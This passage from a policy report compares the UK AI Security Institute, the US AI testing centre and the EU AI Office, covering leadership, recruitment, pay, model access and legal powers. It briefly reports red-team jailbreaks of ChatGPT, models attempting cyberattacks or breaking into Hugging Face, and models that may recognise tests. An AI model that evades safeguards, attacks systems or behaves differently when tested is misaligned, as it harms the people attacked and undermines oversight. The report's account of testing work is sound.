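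The timing gives less support to the idea that the senior hires attracted other researchers. By the time the institute announced Irving and Summerfield, it had already hired 23 technical researchers and planned to reach 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. It now has more than 100. Over the same period it offered unusually high salaries for the public sector, made exceptions to the usual hiring rules and got worldwide publicity from the summit at Bletchley Park. Any of these could have attracted researchers without a famous colleague.

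The institute's London location probably helped too. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, Oxford is about an hour away, and all three research directors in February 2024 came from DeepMind or Oxford. A government in a city without a large lab could copy the institute's pay and hiring rules and still struggle to recruit a researcher like Irving.

Irving's own case is partly a counterexample, since he joined in part because of the shortage of senior people. Well-known scientists may attract junior researchers, who want to learn from them, more than they attract their peers. Application numbers before and after each announcement would help settle this, but the institute does not appear to have published any.

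### Why the labs agreed to testing

In June 2023, when the taskforce had barely begun to hire technical staff, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Two months later, Hogarth would not tell TIME what access the government had secured. At the Bletchley summit in November, nine leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. By February 2024, the institute had started testing unreleased models.

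This sequence suggests that diplomacy got the labs to agree. The prime minister had asked them in person and then invited them to a summit with 28 countries, where refusing would have been awkward. The companies also had their own reasons to agree, since voluntary testing might make binding rules less likely and a government institute's involvement could reassure customers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the institute when it was about five months old and had little finished work to judge.

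The team's skill better explains why the arrangement lasted. Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got hacking tips out of it. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This gives a lab expert attackers who find faults before criminals do. The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, the introduction to a podcast interview, reports that models have become harder to break but that the red team has never failed. It adds that voluntary cooperation works well with the companies that take part, though some companies don't take part.

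Besides its researchers, the institute offers its links with Britain's security agencies, which it works with and draws staff from. These links matter to a lab that wants to know whether a chatbot's answer about anthrax is really dangerous. Personal connections may also matter, since Leung and Irving had worked at OpenAI and Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic. The effect of these connections can't be separated from that of technical skill, because the same hires brought both.

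### What ministers gained from Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Around the same time, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

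Other governments badly wanted this kind of information. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Mythos led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers. Canada's finance minister said the model was serious enough to deserve the attention of all of them. Canada also has an AI safety institute, but the institute did not have access to Mythos. British ministers could ask their own staff what the model could do, while most of their counterparts had to rely on Anthropic's account or on published results.

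This is strong evidence of the institute's standing in the spring of 2026, though its technical reputation was only one possible cause. The government had backed it with £360 million, and Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States. Anthropic also stood to benefit from independent confirmation of its alarming claims about Mythos.

### How the institute lost access in September

The institute's position depended on the US government as well as on the labs. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). For the first time, the company had not given the institute a model to test before release. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although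 Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access.

OpenAI did let the institute test its Astra model that same week, according to Jones. The institute had the same researchers and reputation when dealing with both companies, so a lack of skill cannot explain why it got only one of the two models.

More models followed on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models among those affected by a White House request, which the news site Politico revealed two days later. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and gave as a reason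 "because they're American companies". The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, US testers may simply have finished with Astra before the British got it.

The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American companies could again share models early with Britain. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days between the report of the request and the return of access. They conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged position for granted.

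It is unclear why the White House reversed its request. It may have done so because American companies benefit from the institute's testing, because the British government applied pressure, or because US policy on AI safety was changing more widely. Respected staff could not protect the institute from a decision in Washington, but they may have made it easier to restore access afterwards.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access. Other national institutes, including the American one, already use its free testing software, Inspect, which could become the standard tool for companies that test AI. This kind of influence requires good engineers but no permission from a lab. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against spreading them across too many tasks.

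### Costs and limits

Hogarth's appointment created a conflict of interest because he owned part of Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would test. He agreed to give up his holdings in companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) or safety tools for them, and sold his Anthropic stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported in 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, shares worth $1 million in early 2023 would be worth at most $225 million, and less in practice because issuing new shares to raise money dilutes existing ones. The size of his stake is not public. Hogarth said that he had a mortgage and that the choice was "expensive" but right.

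The sale protected the taskforce's credibility, but few people could afford to do the same. An unpaid chair who must sell valuable shares will usually already be rich. A government that wants experienced AI investors or founders in such posts therefore has few candidates, and many of them will have friends at the labs.

The institute has no regulatory power, so it can tell a company that a model is dangerous but cannot delay the release or order a fix. Sunak defended the institute by saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but companies still decide what to give the institute to examine.

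The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to the labs' "development approaches". Both could be roughly true if companies describe some of their methods in confidence but withhold the training data and the details. Either way, the institute learns what the companies choose to tell it. This matters because testers who see only a finished model may struggle to tell whether it behaves well or has learned to recognise a test, a problem the institute is studying.

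Closeness to the labs may also discourage the institute from criticising them. It relies on their goodwill for access to models, recruits from them and sometimes works with them on research, as under its new agreement with Google DeepMind. A harsh public report could lead a lab to withhold its next model from the institute. It could also hurt the job prospects of temporary staff, who may want to return to a lab.

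There is no evidence that the institute has softened a finding for these reasons. It has publicly reported finding major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, which a tester beholden to the labs would not normally do. But it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot check what it leaves out.

### New ministers and new directors

The institute has served three prime ministers and changed most of its top management. In May 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By late September the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. De Zoete now shares the role with Nate Burnikell, and both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

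Leung had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute's technical staff a colleague in Downing Street. She stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also advises the government's new AI Taskforce on security. This taskforce is separate from the one Hogarth set up in 2023. Its head is Ollie Ilott, the institute's first director, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). People from the institute's early years therefore still work close to the prime minister, though they no longer run the institute.

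The institute's influence was clearest on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham, prime minister since that summer, appeared before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read out parts of the directors' letter, which had arrived the day before. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain about this. The institute also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

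Burnham, the Labour prime minister, called the institute a "global asset" and credited Sunak, a Conservative, with creating it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). This praise from across party lines suggests that the institute no longer depends on the politician who founded it. Burnham also gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and offering its expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

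Burnham told the committee that his intervention came from conversations with other leaders and with the labs as well as from the letter, and he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis two days earlier. Some people at the labs were also saying that governments needed to step in. The institute could support those warnings with its own tests, which helps a prime minister who might otherwise have to take a company's word for them. It is impossible to tell whether Burnham would have acted differently without the letter.

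Burnham also did not announce any power to compel access. He asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, and proposed that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs. Working there could give testers the information about training that they now lack, but it would also bring them closer to the companies they are supposed to judge.

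## The US AI testing centre: three names and repeated changes of leader

The United States founded its own AI testing body in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. Like the UK institute, the US centre tests advanced models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and labs cooperate voluntarily. But it has roughly a tenth of the UK institute's money and much less stable leadership. Two directors left between April and July 2026, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

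The centre has also had three names.

| Name | In use |
|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | November 2023 to June 2025 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to September 2026 |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since about the end of September 2026 |

### A safety institute inside a standards agency

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave the Commerce Department new duties. To carry them out, the department set up an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement science and technical standards. This put the new institute among scientists who were respected but had firm ideas about how to do science. Britain's taskforce, by contrast, started as a separate team whose chair reported to the prime minister.

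In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director. Kelly was a lawyer and White House economic adviser, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* calls her a driving force behind the domestic parts of Biden's order. The chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was a senior NIST scientist who had led work on the agency's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Five more leaders followed in April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The best known was Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety. A former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, he is the closest American counterpart to Geoffrey Irving.

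During Kelly's year in charge, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). It also began working with similar bodies abroad. Kelly, who had no research record in AI, thus secured the kind of access that the UK institute had obtained through a prime minister. Christiano's and Tabassi's reputations may have helped, but political influence seems to have mattered in both countries.

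### Objections to Christiano

Some NIST employees opposed Christiano's appointment before Raimondo announced it. At least two anonymous sources told the technology news site VentureBeat that staff members and scientists were threatening to resign. They feared that the institute might become less objective because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future. One source alleged that the department had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. Raimondo reportedly chose him herself.

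A disagreement about method lay behind this. NIST's scientists are used to measuring things that already exist, while much of Christiano's field concerns the dangers of AI systems nobody has built yet. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that he understood their apprehension about testing for "hypothetical risks". But he defended the appointment, noting that Biden's order had asked for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which he considered Christiano "extremely qualified". He also thought the government should celebrate hiring someone quickly.

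Two anonymous sources do not show how many people objected, and NIST's director publicly welcomed Christiano and the other new leaders in April. But the complaint about speed is understandable, because NIST's hiring rules exist to prevent favouritism. The UK institute also hires quickly, but under conditions that an outside regulator sets and checks. A similar check might have reassured NIST staff about how the department chose Christiano, though it would have done little for those who objected to his beliefs.

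### The second name

Kelly left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. Later that month Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, recent recruits who are easier to dismiss than established staff. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. The staff had not been invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

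Axios could not tell whether officials disliked the institute's work or were removing the people who were easiest to fire. Any unit that a government builds quickly is vulnerable to such firings because nearly all its staff are recent hires. The institute was also vulnerable because it was closely tied to one president. The legal publication Lawfare found cuts there less surprising than cuts elsewhere in NIST, because the Biden administration had set the institute up to advance its own approach to AI.

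The institute survived under another name. In May the administration was planning to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). By June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had dropped the word "safety" and announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

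The centre's work changed less than Lutnick's language suggests. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new tasks were to compare American models with those of rival countries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. These tasks probably made the centre easier for Republicans to support, and its reports on Chinese models later won it defenders in both parties.

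### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. He was out after four days. Burns had inside knowledge of two of the labs the centre tests, but one of them, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the government. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply-chain risk.

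The government technology site MeriTalk says the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a milder account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. In that account, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

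The accounts differ on who made the decision and on whether Burns had started the job. The department gave no reason for the decision, but the Post's explanation fits the circumstances. If that explanation is right, the Commerce Department probably chose Burns without clearing him with the White House, since his employment history was not a secret.

The episode may make it harder to recruit from the labs. Most people who know how companies build frontier models learned it by working at one. If a lab's dispute with the government can disqualify its former staff, the pool of candidates shrinks, and nobody can predict which lab will be next. Candidates also have to consider how long the job will last. The mission, learning and later career gains can make up for lower pay, but only over time. Someone who leaves a lab may give up shares that vest over several years, and would get little in return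 from a government job that lasted less than a week.

### An order to stop publishing

Under its second name, the centre had published several evaluations of AI models, including reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause its public reports while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

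Trump had signed that order on 2 June. It asks companies, again voluntarily, to let the government see frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. It also creates a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, explains in a letter to the White House that responsibility for this process went to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing.

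There are reasonable arguments for keeping some of this work secret. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to choose which model to use, and developers could train their models to score well on a test they had seen. The order also came soon after Anthropic held back Mythos because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Budd accepts that the NSA has expertise the government needs, but he argues that published findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible.

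The halt was only partial. In July the centre and the UK institute released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites this assessment in a letter to Lutnick. He also complains that recent evaluations of Chinese models leave out their propaganda and censorship, which the centre was supposed to study under Trump's own AI Action Plan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, states without qualification that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

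There are no figures on whether the halt has driven away staff or applicants, but it probably makes the work less attractive. A tester who cannot publish has less to show the next employer, which would matter most to young researchers on short appointments. Someone who took a pay cut to protect the public may also find the work less worthwhile if nobody outside government sees the findings. The UK institute, by contrast, published its findings on Mythos and offers recruits the chance to publish.

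The NSA has long employed first-rate mathematicians who publish little of their work, and some people would gladly give up publishing for access to classified information about real threats. But an agency that recruits on those terms tells candidates so from the start. The US centre's staff joined a unit that published, and many of them may have chosen it partly for that reason.

### Chris Fall's three months

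Chris Fall had managed research as head of the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, but he had not come from a frontier lab. When he was appointed, a Commerce Department spokesman praised him for the scientific leadership needed to evaluate frontier models.

He took over a centre with many overseers. In about April, the month Fall arrived, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports that in May the department deleted a web page about testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI and never explained why.

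In June, Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Cairncross held technical meetings there too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he was also at odds with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, over who should lead the response to AI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of security flaws across government. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre, NDTV points out, although finding such flaws is close to the centre's main work.

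On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning. An official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. The April announcement had called him simply "the next Director". In his letter, Khanna asks Lutnick to explain reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting head while keeping his main job. He had been at NIST for three weeks and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but almost 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre still did not have one.

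### What a respected leader can do without political backing

Burns and Fall had nearly opposite strengths, and neither lasted in the job. Two people are too few to support a firm rule, but their cases and the centre's earlier history suggest what technical standing can and cannot achieve.

A director whom researchers respect can attract good staff, judge which tests are worth running and talk to lab scientists as an equal, but all of this takes months or years. A director also cannot publish a report that the White House wants to withhold, and needs help from other officials to get secure computers and a larger budget. Despite his technical record, Burns did not stay in the job long enough to begin. Christiano's case shows the value of a patron, since the secretary who reportedly chose him could appoint him despite objections from staff.

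Backing from one senior politician may not be enough either. Fall had the Commerce Department's support at first, but three or four other parts of the government wanted control of AI testing. Kelly's White House connections helped her in 2024 but probably hurt her in 2025. Britain's institute has been luckier, because a Labour prime minister adopted it after a Conservative had founded it.

The centre's technical work also depends less on its director than the turmoil might suggest. The centre produced the Kimi K3 assessment with British colleagues the month Fall resigned. Budd credits NIST's experts as a group with winning the labs' trust. A team with established methods can probably run for some time under an acting director. But it is less likely to win an argument with the NSA over who should test a model, or to persuade a researcher at a lab that a job at the centre will still exist in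 two years.

### The third name and the move towards the White House

The third name came from Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". He met the heads of the largest AI companies at the end of September 2026. On 30 September NIST updated the centre's careers page, which now uses "SI" in place of "AI". The agency's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The centre's tasks appear unchanged.

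A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (*Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, CBS News, 2026). One of its four leaders is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump also put in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority.

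On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a wish to have the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. By November the arrangement seemed looser. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

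Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these posts. Others think that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The British case partly supports that second view. The UK taskforce grew fast while it was close to the prime minister, but he had also given it £100 million and had a personal stake in its success. The American officials would move without an announced budget increase, and Congress controls their budget anyway.

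The two men who would supervise them have treated the centre differently. Kratsios told Congress in July that it needed more resources. Cairncross helped to stop its reports, and his office asked labs in September not to share new models with the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. The move could well strengthen the centre if Kratsios has more influence. If Cairncross has more, the centre may become better informed and more powerful inside government while the public learns even less about its work.

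### Money, pay and vacancies

The centre received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. The gap is wider when measured against the UK institute's 2025 settlement of £80 million a year, which is $108 million at $1.35 to the pound, or almost 11 times the centre's funding. That settlement excludes the £120 million that Britain added in October 2026.

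The centre's $10 million budget would pay the salaries of about 50 people at the General Schedule cap of $197,200, leaving nothing for benefits or computing. The UK institute has about 200 staff, more than half of them technical. Anthropic spends $10 million on its employees about every 13 hours. The AI Action Plan gave the centre 17 tasks, so its budget allows less than $600,000 per task. That is less than half of what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year.

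NIST's *Careers at CAISI* does not list the centre's salaries or the size of its staff. Its employees work for a federal agency, so the federal pay cap presumably applies to most of them. The centre has not announced anything like the UK institute's technical allowance.

The centre describes itself as a "startup within government", almost the same phrase that the UK institute uses. It has offices in Washington and in central San Francisco, close to OpenAI and Anthropic, so researchers at those labs can join without moving across the country. Employees must generally work in person and must be US citizens, while the UK institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality. The citizenship requirement excludes many researchers at American labs who came from abroad, although it would be hard to let all of them take part in the centre's work with the intelligence agencies.

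On 30 September 2026, the centre's careers page listed six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. None of them was hiring. The only way to join that the page mentioned was a research associateship through the National Academies, which takes applicants for the applied systems team twice a year.

The centre gives no reason for the lack of vacancies. The budget may have run out, or managers may be waiting for a permanent director or for the outcome of the move to the White House. While it has no vacancies, the centre is not losing candidates to higher salaries, and raising the pay cap would do little to help it grow. Pay may already affect how many of its present staff stay, and it would matter again for recruitment once the centre started hiring.

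### What Congress and OpenAI have asked for

Members of both parties want a larger centre. In April 2026 a group of House members wrote a letter, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), supporting 2027 funding for NIST and the centre. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, which would nearly match the UK institute's funding. He proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it.

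At the July hearing, Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more money and linked this to staffing. He said the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, so he wants an organisation that can recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Federal programmes such as the Tech Force use the same idea. Obernolte stressed that the centre's work was urgent, citing that week's news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

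OpenAI also wants a stronger centre. Its plan for federal oversight, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in early June, would make the centre the government's main institution for AI safety. OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* asks for permanent legal status and funding, access to classified computers, and flexible hiring powers to attract top technical staff. Agencies can already skip much of the usual rating and ranking for AI posts, so new hiring powers would have to cover pay or vetting to make much difference. The company also wants a civilian agency to evaluate frontier models, whereas Trump's order gave the NSA the leading role (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026).

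OpenAI has its own interests here. Under its plan, the centre would evaluate models, but developers would decide whether to release them. A respected government tester that cannot block a release could suit a company that wants customers to trust its models. Still, most of what OpenAI asks for would help the centre, whatever the company's motives.

Obernolte's bill would make it harder for a president to close the centre, and a larger budget would let it hire again. But the White House could still remove a director after four days or hold back a report, unless Congress also wrote protections against this into the law.

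## The EU AI Office: legal powers and slow recruitment

The British and American testers depend on labs' cooperation, but the European Union's AI Office can compel it. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from companies that build general-purpose AI models, inspect the models, and fine companies that break the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and recruits under the Commission's ordinary staffing rules. The office took 18 months to appoint a head of its AI Safety unit and more than two years to appoint a lead scientific adviser.

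### What the law allows

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the office's three main powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act it can require technical documentation, summaries of training data and other records. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with access to source code, and appoint outside experts to help. Under Article 93 it can tell a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

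Companies' duties under the law began a year before these powers did. During that year the office held "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the law (Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). Meta declined to sign. The 27 signed while both of the office's senior scientific posts were vacant, so the coming legal penalties probably mattered more to them than the office's technical reputation. The UK institute, by contrast, had to rely on diplomacy and skill.

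The law covers only models that companies offer in the EU, so a lab can probably avoid the office's oversight of a model by keeping it off the European market.

### From application to contract

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), published in July, invites applications from contract agents in two "function groups", the EU's broad bands for such staff. Technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists belong to group IV, the highest, and paralegals to group III. Group IV covers grades 13 to 18, and the starting grade depends on qualifications and experience.

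The technology profile covers people who train large models, study their inner workings, protect them from theft, know the chips they run on, or forecast their economic effects. Experience in regulation helps but is not required.

An engineer applying to the AI Office must be a citizen of an EU country, with thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. English counts as an official language, so the language rule excludes few engineers from the continent, though it would exclude an Irish candidate who spoke only English.

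An engineer must then register both with the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which runs recruitment for the EU institutions, and through the AI Office's own form, which was due by noon on 8 September 2026. Neither registration is an application for a particular job. When a vacancy arises, officials search the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. The engineer has to pass the test to be eligible for recruitment, but passing does not guarantee an offer. The call mentions no coding exercise or research interview like those the UK institute uses, although the interviewers could ask technical questions.

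A successful candidate gets a one-year contract in Brussels, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Rules on conflicts of interest also apply.

Hiring for the AI Office usually takes several months, according to Transformer. It could take much longer under the 2026 call, because the Commission expects vacancies to arise throughout 2027. Someone who applied in September 2026 might start in January 2027 or wait more than a year to hear anything.

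Contract agents do not fill permanent posts in the EU budget, so the Commission can add them without enlarging its permanent staff. But enforcing the AI Act is permanent work, and these contracts force experienced people to leave after six years unless they find another way to stay. If the technology specialists it recruited in 2024 are on the same terms, the office will have to start replacing them in about 2030.

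### Pay after EU tax

The Commission's call lists no salary. Transformer found a range of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job postings in 2025, or about €47,000 to €102,000, without separating contract agents from other staff. EU employees pay a lower EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. Those who move to Brussels from another country usually also receive an allowance of 16% of basic pay, which offsets much of what they lose in tax and contributions. Take-home pay therefore depends on a recruit's grade, family and previous home.

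The tax advantage narrows the gap with American labs but cannot close it. A single person earning $350,000 in San Francisco, the minimum salary for Anthropic's alignment science post, keeps very roughly $215,000 after federal, state and payroll taxes. Even if an EU recruit on $120,000 paid no tax, the difference would be about $95,000 a year, not counting any shares.

Take-home pay in Brussels is closer to London's. A recruit to the UK institute on £90,000 keeps about £63,000 ($85,000) after tax and national insurance, and someone at the top of the Brussels range could well take home as much. Someone at the bottom of that range takes home far less than recruits in either city.

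### Forty planned posts

At the end of July 2026, some news reports gave the impression that a new enforcement team had already started work. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press story by McNeil (2026), had a headline that called it a team of "38 bureaucrats". AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) said the EU had "rolled out a new team" and was expanding the office by 38 people.

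Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission had proposed 38 extra employees, subject to the 2027 EU budget. The July call's estimate of about 40 contract posts over 2027 probably refers to the same expansion. In the call, the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment. The AI Safety unit already had 38 staff, which may have added to the confusion.

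The European Parliament gave final approval to the EU's 2027 budget in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). It is unclear whether the budget kept all the proposed AI Office posts.

The office has grown, but more slowly than it planned. Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that it had 100 staff in May 2025 and wanted 140 by the end of that year. By the autumn it had more than 125, according to Transformer, and another 35 were due by December, which would have brought the total to at least 160. The 2026 figures come from an official who spoke to Soares and from the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, whose reply to a parliamentary question was reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

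| Date | Whole office | AI Safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 100 | Not given |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given |
| Between April and July 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 |
| Late July 2026 | 145 | 38 |

Seven months after the deadline, the office was still at least 15 people short of its autumn 2025 plan. The counts for the safety unit also differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave yet another figure for the unit that evaluates models. A few people may have left, or the sources may have counted temporary staff differently.

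Only about two in seven of the office's staff work on AI safety. The others include 34 people in the regulation and compliance unit, who also enforce the law, and staff who promote robotics, medical AI and innovation. The UK institute, which has no law to enforce, said it employed around 250 people in August 2025, according to Transformer. It said it employed about 200 in June 2026.

### What members of Parliament asked for

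Members of the European Parliament have pressed for more staff since the office's first year. In December 2024 the German member Axel Voss argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. In July 2026 they had 72 between them. In an opinion piece in the European Business Review, Voss complained that the office's staff were spread across too many other tasks, and pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 people to the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

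After the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked Virkkunen how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

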